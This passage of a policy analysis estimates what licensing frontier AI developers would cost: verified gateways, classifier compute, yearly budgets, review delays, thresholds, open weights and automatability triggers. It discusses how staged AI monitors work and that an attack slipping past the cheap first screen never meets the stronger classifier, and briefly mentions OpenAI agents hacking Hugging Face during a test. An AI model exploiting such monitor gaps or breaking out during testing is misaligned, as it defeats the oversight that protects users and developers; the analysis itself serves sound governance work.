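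Mathematical proof is expensive per line, but proving a small component can be cheap. At $400,000 per person-year, the 25 person-years of the seL4 project come to $10 million, or about $1,300 for each of the 7,500 verified lines. The 12 person-years spent on verifying the kernel come to $640 a line on their own. At the higher rate, a 500-line gateway would cost about $670,000, and five components of that size would cost $3.3 million.

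A new project might pay much less than this estimate if it uses existing tools and proofs written by AI, while a team with no experience of verification might pay more. The per-line price also cannot be extended to large programs, because effort grows faster than program size. At $1,300 a line, a million lines would cost $1.3 billion, which would be an underestimate.

### Computing for the monitors

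Safeguards that run whenever a customer uses a model can cost more than all the paperwork. Companies have published several figures since 2025.

| Date | Safeguard | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", which screen requests and answers | 23.7 per cent more computing |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's redesigned version | About 1 per cent more computing |
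| January 2026 | Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's classifiers and automated investigators | About 20 per cent more computing for the activity they monitor |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's monitoring is 20 times less efficient than Anthropic's. A classifier that checks a conversation for help with weapons has a narrower task than a system that investigates whatever an agent does over several hours.

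Anthropic achieved most of its saving in computing by checking in stages. A test that needs very little computing screens every exchange, and a classifier that needs more examines only those that seem suspicious. Suppose the test adds 0.5 per cent to the computing, and the classifier would add 20 per cent if it examined every exchange but examines only one in 50. Together they add 0.5 + 20/50 = 0.9 per cent.

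The saving reduces safety, because an attack that gets past the lighter test never reaches the more compute-intensive one. An examiner would therefore have to evaluate the two tests together. She should also check whether the low computing use depends on the kind of traffic. If agents produced suspicious-looking commands ten times as often as ordinary conversations do, the same arrangement would add 4.5 per cent.

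### A budget for one year

The table gives a low and a high case for a covered developer that releases two major models a year. Every input is an assumption, chosen to be plausible and easy to change, unless the table cites a published figure for it.

| Input | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employee for a year, with overheads | $400,000 | $400,000 | Assumption |
| Examiner's fee per model | $300,000 | $2 million | Low: Brundage and colleagues' lowest AAL-1 estimate. High: assumption, half of the $4 million that each of five clients would pay |
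| Staff preparing evidence, per model | 5 person-years | 20 person-years | Assumption |
| Computing for tests, per model | $500,000 | $5 million | Assumption |
| Engineering the architecture | 15 person-years | 150 person-years | Assumption, with the cost spread over three years |
| Response posts staffed day and night | 1 | 4 | Assumption, with five people per post |
| Computing that the safeguards cover | 40 per cent of revenue | 40 per cent of revenue | Assumption |
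| Extra computing for the safeguards | 1 per cent | 20 per cent | Published figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, applied by assumption to all covered computing |
| Changes that need a new examination | 4 a year | 12 a year | Assumption |
| Cost of each such change | 15 per cent of one model's fee and evidence | 15 per cent of one model's fee and evidence | Assumption, borrowed from the FDA's fee for significant changes |

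The 15 or 150 person-years of engineering include building and verifying small components such as the gateway. By the earlier estimate, five verified components would take about eight person-years, more than half of the 15 in the low case. The low case would therefore apply only to a developer whose system already met most of the standard.

In the budget, only the cost of computing for the safeguards differs between a developer with $500 million in revenue (the threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act) and one with $50 billion. Budget amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

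| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner's fee | 0.6 | 4 |
| Preparing the evidence | 5 | 26 |
| Engineering the architecture | 2 | 20 |
| Staff who respond to alerts | 2 | 8 |
| Repeating the work after changes | 1.7 | 27 |
| **Subtotal** | **11.3** | **85** |
| Computing for the safeguards, at $500 million in revenue | 2 | 40 |
| **Total at $500 million** | **13.3 (2.7% of revenue)** | **125 (25%)** |
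| Computing for the safeguards, at $50 billion in revenue | 200 | 4,000 |
| **Total at $50 billion** | **211 (0.4% of revenue)** | **4,085 (8.2%)** |

The range is too wide to summarise with a single figure, but the examiner's fee is never more than 5 per cent of the total anywhere in it. Even if the developer chose a deeper audit at $5 million per model, the fee would add only $6 million to the high case, plus about $5 million for repeated examinations. A legislature that subsidised the fee would therefore make certification only slightly cheaper.

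For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, computing makes up about 95 per cent of the cost in the low case and 98 per cent in the high case. Such a company would probably need larger teams than the budget allows for. But if everything except computing cost ten times as much, the total in the high case would rise only from 8.2 to 9.7 per cent of revenue.

It would also have a strong reason to reduce the computing cost. Cutting the extra computing from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would save $3 billion a year, enough to employ 7,500 people at the budget's rate. Anthropic's experience suggests that large reductions are possible for some safeguards. This gives the authority another reason to specify the share of attacks a monitor must catch rather than the monitor to be used.

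Computing is a much smaller share of costs for the developer with $500 million. In the high case, two thirds of its costs would remain even if the safeguards needed no computing. Releasing one model a year instead of two would save $15 million in fees and evidence, but the bill would still be 22 per cent of revenue.

Changes are expensive in the high case because the developer makes one a month that needs a new examination. If a change control plan covered ten of the year's 12 changes, the cost would fall from $27 million to $4.5 million. The developer would still have to run the tests the plan required, but software could run many of them. Marino and Lane go further and propose algorithms that continuously check whether an AI system complies with the law and repair it when it doesn't. Continuous checking would suit the approved settings and permissions, but automatic repair is riskier because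 a program allowed to alter the safeguards could also be used to disable them.

### How much of this would be new

The budget includes everything a certified developer would spend on these safeguards, even what it would spend without a licence. The same ambiguity caused the dispute over the European figures. A legal requirement would not add the cost of classifiers and on-call staff for a frontier developer that already has them.

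If a developer already pays the full cost of running its safeguards, the fee, evidence, engineering and repeated work would come to between $9.3 million and $77 million a year. That is 0.02 to 0.15 per cent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, and 1.9 to 15 per cent for one with $500 million. Some of this work would not be new either, since developers already test their models before release.

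These lower figures would understate the cost if the standard required a developer to extend its safeguards. A licence that required monitoring during all tests and training would add computing that OpenAI and Anthropic were not paying for in the tests that led to the 2026 breaches. The 40 per cent in the budget is especially uncertain because a developer may spend less on training a model than on serving it to customers, or several times more.

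The budget leaves out two costs. The authority would need its own specialists, and if it recovered their cost from developers, as the NRC largely does, the fee would rise. Also, if the examiner rejected the monitor, the developer would have to redesign it and repeat many of the tests. A one-in-four chance of having to repeat all the evidence and the examination for a model would add $7.5 million a year to the expected cost in the high case.

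A legislature could lower the fixed costs by letting developers share some of the work. Participants in the workshop for Renda and colleagues suggested that small companies use shared platforms to divide the cost of a quality system, and some pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for small companies. The small verified parts of a safety architecture are the most obvious candidates for sharing. If five developers shared the $3.3 million cost of the gateway and four similar components, each would pay about $670,000. An error in the shared specification would weaken all five systems, so the authority should examine that specification more thoroughly than a single developer's.

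## What delay would cost, and who would bear it

The delay cost of a licence is what the developer and everyone else who would have gained from an earlier release lose because of the wait for a decision. It is easy to overstate because the revenue a developer postpones is larger than the profit it loses.

Suppose a company expects a new model to add $10 billion a year to its revenue, and a review holds the model back for 90 days. The company postpones

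$10 billion × 90/365 ≈ $2.5 billion

in revenue, almost 500 times the price of a $5 million audit. How much it gets back depends mainly on what ends the model's commercial life. If customers would use the model for a year whenever it came out, the company still earns its $10 billion, three months late. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that costs it about $250 million. If a rival's better model is going to take the customers away on a fixed date, the company never sees any of the $2.5 billion.

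A delay reduces the company's profit by less than its revenue, because the company doesn't pay for computing to serve customers it doesn't have. The table assumes that this computing would have cost half of the lost revenue.

| Length of review | Revenue postponed | Profit lost if the company later recovers 90 per cent | Profit lost if it recovers 50 per cent | Profit lost if it recovers nothing |
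|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $820 million | $41 million | $205 million | $410 million |
| 60 days | $1.6 billion | $82 million | $410 million | $820 million |
| 90 days | $2.5 billion | $123 million | $616 million | $1.2 billion |
| 180 days | $4.9 billion | $247 million | $1.2 billion | $2.5 billion |

The smallest loss in the table is nearly three times the $15 million that the earlier budget's high case allows for examining one model and preparing the evidence. An authority could therefore save such a developer money by charging higher fees and deciding sooner. If the company recovers half the revenue, each day of review costs it about $6.8 million in profit, enough to employ 17 more examiners for a year. Congress made a similar bargain with drug companies in 1992. The companies pay fees, the FDA commits to targets for review times, and decisions have come much faster since.

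The delay includes only the time that a review adds before release. If the developer would have spent 60 days on its own tests anyway and the examiner starts at the same time, a 90-day review adds 30 days.

The developer's loss is also a poor measure of society's. If customers buy a rival's model instead and find it nearly as good, most of the lost profit goes to the rival. If no other model can do the work, the customers may lose more than the developer does. For example, if they would gain $5 billion a year from the model beyond what they pay for it, a 90-day delay costs them up to $1.2 billion. The developer may make up its sales later, but a hospital cannot make up for the help its patients missed during the delay.

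### A tax or a speed limit

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in late 2025, Scott Alexander argues that safety rules would barely slow American developers. He put the annual budget of METR, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, at $5 million and that of Apollo Research at $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work and compared that with at least $25 billion to train a future model, so testing would add about a thousandth to the cost.

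People at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested that the total would be 1 per cent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for later demands, such as outside audits. On these figures, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could still train one about 9.8 times the size.

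Rohit Krishnan objected in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, that Alexander's sum works only if a company can keep safety work separate from its other work. He estimated that Facebook's legal department had about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 staff, or 2.5 per cent, and argued that it strained the business by far more than that. He conceded that it presumably prevents enough trouble to be worth it. Alexander replied in the comments that his tenfold increase already covered this friction, so Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 per cent as a reasonable insider's view of the extra cost, but said he thought of friction as a limit on speed, not a tax.

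The difference between money spent and time lost matters when progress compounds. Suppose a team improves a system by 2 per cent in every ten-day cycle. If a sign-off adds one day to each cycle, the team ends the year about 6 per cent behind where it would have been. If the sign-off takes five days because the reviewer is busy, the team ends up 21 per cent behind. The reviewer's salary may be the same in both cases. Shares of spending or staff are therefore poor measures of lost speed. The same is true of an estimate in O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, that the average firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks.

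Neither writer has measured the friction. Alexander's multiplier comes from informal conversations, and Krishnan gives no figure for the strain at Facebook. More importantly for a licence, Alexander was estimating the cost of laws that require testing and disclosure but don't make anyone wait for permission. He puts America's lead over China at one to two years. A 90-day wait before every release would cut that lead by between an eighth and a quarter, at least as measured by the models customers can use.

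A release licence would still let the developer continue training and use the new model internally, so it would slow sales much more than research. A training licence like the one in *Certified Safe* would slow research too, and Krishnan's objection is strongest against that kind of licence.

He also worries that rules accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of September 2001. Alexander, by contrast, concludes from 2001 that modest rules that prevent a disaster may spare the industry harsher ones later, because governments overreact after disasters.

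### Whether a licence would protect incumbents

Large developers might accept delay if it hurt their smaller rivals more. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, called licensing a potent force for centralisation. The usual argument is that approval has high fixed costs, that few examiners can grant it and that established companies influence the standard. Newcomers therefore find it harder to compete, whatever lawmakers intended.

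The part about fixed costs is credible, since they took a much larger share of the smaller developer's revenue in the earlier budget. Delay widens this gap because an established company can sell its old model while it waits. A newcomer with no product may be spending $10 million a month, so a 90-day review would cost it $30 million before it earns anything. The opinion newsletter amuse on X adds that investors and engineers may leave a small developer while it is under a stop-work order, so that little of the company remains by the time it wins its case.

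O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that Europe's data protection law drove about a third of available apps out of the Google Play store and cut the benefit consumers got from the app market by about a third. However, that law applied to app makers of every size, while most proposals for regulating frontier AI would cover only a few companies.

A shortage of examiners can do as much damage as a high fee. Suppose two organisations each review one model at a time and take 90 days per review, so together they finish about eight a year. If five developers each submit two models a year, the backlog grows by two reviews a year, and the wait for a new submission grows by about three months a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, revoking a verifier's licence would send all its clients to the remaining verifiers at once. But the bill does not make developers wait for a favourable assessment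 before releasing a model, so a queue would hurt them less than it would if they needed a licence to release.

Amuse on X proposes that Congress require examiners to publish their waiting times and give written reasons for a rejection. Both requirements would be cheap and useful. Amuse on X also proposes that Congress consider letting developers carry valid evidence from one examiner to another. This would save a developer from repeating a year's work, but it would also make it easier to leave a strict examiner. The new examiner should at least receive all the old one's findings, including the unfavourable ones.

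Influence over the standard is harder to prove. Howard feared that an undemocratic licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world, which would make the board valuable to any company able to capture it. Amuse on X reports that Vice President Vance was uneasy in September 2026 that frontier companies themselves were asking for rules. The companies' support doesn't prove that they expect protection, since they may simply prefer one federal law to many state ones.

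The FRONTIER Act raises a more specific concern. The U.S. House text requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it incorporates widely accepted approaches, including the industry's. Existing companies largely decide what those approaches are, so a newcomer with a safer but unfamiliar method would have more to explain than a company that copied its competitors.

### What thresholds can fix

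Most of the argument about fixed costs fails if the law exempts small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that a high threshold spares start-ups, reduces the pressure towards market concentration and lets a government with few experts focus its oversight where it is most needed. A spending threshold should also need changing less often than one based on a model's technical features.

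Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an average of about $3.3 billion a year, can fall into the tier that needs a verifier. In the high case, the safeguards would cost $85 million, excluding computing, which is 2.6 per cent of that annual spending. A company of that size would notice the expense but could still compete. A threshold might even help challengers below it, which could release their models while the market leader waited for an answer.

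An exemption also covers dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may not be enough if models well behind the frontier pose serious risks, and that they have no very good answer to this. A law could instead apply to any company whose model had dangerous abilities, but they warn that companies would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. The authority would have to look for them itself.

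The FRONTIER Act could also leave some large developers out of its two upper tiers, which cover only developers with both high spending and high revenue. A developer with wealthy investors could spend $20 billion on a model for its own use, sell nothing and stay out of even the middle tier, where the annual audit begins. Congress could close this gap by dropping the revenue test for developers above some level of spending.

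### Models with public weights

Thresholds help developers much less if they publish their weights. A large company cannot keep its monitor and sandbox around copies that other people run, so a licence that required both would amount to a ban on publishing. Small companies and universities that build on those models would lose access to them, even though they would be exempt from the licence.

Howard opposes licensing because, he argues, nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as nobody can make a pen that cannot write a blackmail note. A regulator that insisted on such a guarantee would have to limit the public to a narrow service, such as a chatbot, while the company's own staff kept the full model. If AI became very powerful, the gap between staff and public would itself be dangerous, and outsiders would have a strong reason to steal the weights. Howard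 would instead regulate risky uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and let researchers everywhere study open models and find their faults.

His worry about concentrated power is serious, and private weights put outside researchers at a disadvantage. But he also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That claim was easier to defend in 2023, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. One could call the test a use, but then a rule about uses would have to apply inside the laboratory, which is much of what a development licence would do.

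The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so it requires the developer to publish a report but does not forbid the release. A licensing authority could go a little further and judge open-weight models by their capabilities alone, assuming that someone will remove every safeguard. It could then allow the release of models below a capability limit without an approved architecture, but it would have to refuse those above the limit because nobody can recall published weights.

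### How approval can freeze a design

An approved design has an advantage over a better one that nobody has approved yet. American nuclear power is the standard example. All seven reactor designs the NRC lists as certified use ordinary water as a coolant, and the agency developed many of its rules around such reactors. Water-cooled plants run at high pressure, so their containment has to withstand a burst of steam. A reactor cooled by molten salt runs at much lower pressure, but its designer has had to argue which rules should apply to it and what should replace the rest. In December 2023 the NRC issued its first construction permit in more than 50 years for a reactor cooled by something other than ordinary water.

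Another cause, besides regulation, was the US Navy's choice of water-cooled reactors for its submarines in the 1950s, which gave power companies experience to build on. Approval can also make familiar things expensive. According to O'Keefe and Frazier, quality requirements create a "nuclear premium" even for ordinary materials, which one study put at 23 per cent of the cost of concrete and 41 per cent of the cost of steel.

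A similar thing could happen to a monitor. Suppose an authority has approved one that reads a model's written reasoning and misses 1 per cent of attacks. A researcher then invents one that reads the model's internal activity and misses 0.5 per cent, but approval takes 90 days. The developer can keep selling with the old monitor, so it loses little by waiting. If attackers make 10,000 attempts in that time, about 50 more get past the old monitor than would have got past the new one. Or the developer may decide that the improvement isn't worth an application and keep the old monitor indefinitely.

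When a developer tightens a safeguard, the authority could let the change take effect immediately and review it afterwards. This needs some care, since Boeing added MCAS to correct the way the 737 MAX handled, and the system contributed to two fatal crashes. The developer should have to notify the authority and keep the old version ready to restore.

A standard based on results avoids part of the problem, because a new kind of monitor can pass as soon as it catches enough attacks. But the official test can also lock in existing designs. If it consists of written reasoning with hidden signs of an attack, it can't assess a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. The authority would need to accept new tests as well as new monitors. The FRONTIER Act's rule that verifiers lose their licences when their methods become obsolete helps by giving them a reason to keep their methods current.

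### What the public would get in return

The main benefit of a licence would be the harm it prevented. Suppose a 90-day review costs the developer $616 million in lost profit and $15 million in fees and evidence, and take the total as a rough stand-in for the cost to society. To be worth it, the review would have to reduce the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points. If the worst plausible accident cost $1 billion, the threshold in most of the bills, the review would have to reduce its chance by 63 points, which is hardly credible. For a 30-day review, the figures fall to 0.2 and 22 points. A long review therefore makes sense only for models that might cause losses far above the threshold, or deaths that a dollar figure does not capture.

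Nobody has measured how much a review of a safety architecture reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Alexander writes that halving the chance of a near-term disaster would probably justify adding 1 per cent to training costs. That seems right, but the halving is an assumption. In the Gujarat experiment, researchers were able to measure a benefit from better auditing because they could go back to the factories and test the smoke.

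The delay itself might provide some of the benefit. O'Keefe and Frazier mention a proposal for an "adaptation buffer", such as six months in which a developer may not distribute the weights of its most advanced models. Defenders could use the time to fix the weaknesses that such a model would find. The developer may benefit too. Alexander points out that a data centre secure enough to contain a hostile AI would also help to protect against Chinese spies.

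One review could also replace many separate ones. As an invented example, suppose 200 large customers each check a model before buying it, and each check costs the customer $50,000 and the developer $20,000. The total would be $14 million, about as much as the examination and evidence cost in the high case. A certificate that halved this work would save $7 million. The saving would disappear if customers did not trust the certificate or if states kept their own reviews.

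Customer confidence is even harder to price. A hospital that has put off using an AI agent may go ahead once an independent body has certified it, which gives the developer a sale. But the hospital may also treat the certificate as a guarantee and stop checking the agent's work.

Insurers have a different problem, which is that one flaw could cause many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a one in 1,000 chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about one claim a year and needs only a modest reserve. If a single flaw in the model would hit all 1,000 customers together, the average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion at once. An examination that looked for shared weaknesses could help the insurer set a price or a coverage limit.

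For frontier AI, no one appears to have measured how much a single review saves or how certification affects sales and insurance premiums. The costs are easier to estimate than the benefits, but that doesn't mean they are larger.

### Rules that wait for automation

In a paper the Institute for Law and AI published in January 2026, O'Keefe and Frazier suggest a way to avoid imposing the costs too early. A legislature could pass a rule now and delay its effect until AI could cheaply do most of the compliance work, such as testing other models, watching for incidents and writing reports. They call this an automatability trigger. They say they are on opposite sides of the debate about how much to regulate AI, but both expect AI systems to take over much of this work.

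Their example is a law against exporting the weights of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Experts now have to do much of the testing by hand. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify the models it covered. The tool's false positive and false negative rates could each be no higher than 1 per cent. It would have to be available to every covered company on fair terms, cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation, and produce a summary that people could check.

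This would help small companies more than a threshold does, because it would limit the cost for everyone the law covers. Software companies would also know that a market for such tools was coming. O'Keefe and Frazier add that if a company used an approved tool properly, regulators could inspect it less often or presume that it was complying.

They acknowledge that software cannot shorten a waiting period fixed by law, guard a data centre's doors or replace the people in tests that need human attackers. Regulators would find it hard to measure how much a tool saved. A criminal might also use the tool's verdicts to train a model to be better at making pathogens. Most seriously, dangerous models might arrive before the tools that must exist for the law to take effect.

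The sample clause makes that last problem worse. To be 95 per cent confident that the tool misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models, the secretary would need, by the rule of three, to see it catch every one of about 300 models known to be dangerous. Far fewer than that exist. A secretary who disliked the law could also decline to make the finding. A trigger seems reasonable for reports and routine paperwork, where lateness does little harm, but a rule against releasing a model behind inadequate barriers should not depend on one.

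Another flaw in the clause is that it caps the price of an evaluation but not the time it takes, and delay can cost far more. If a $10,000 evaluation held up the $10 billion model for a week, the developer would lose about $48 million in profit, assuming it later recovered half of the revenue.
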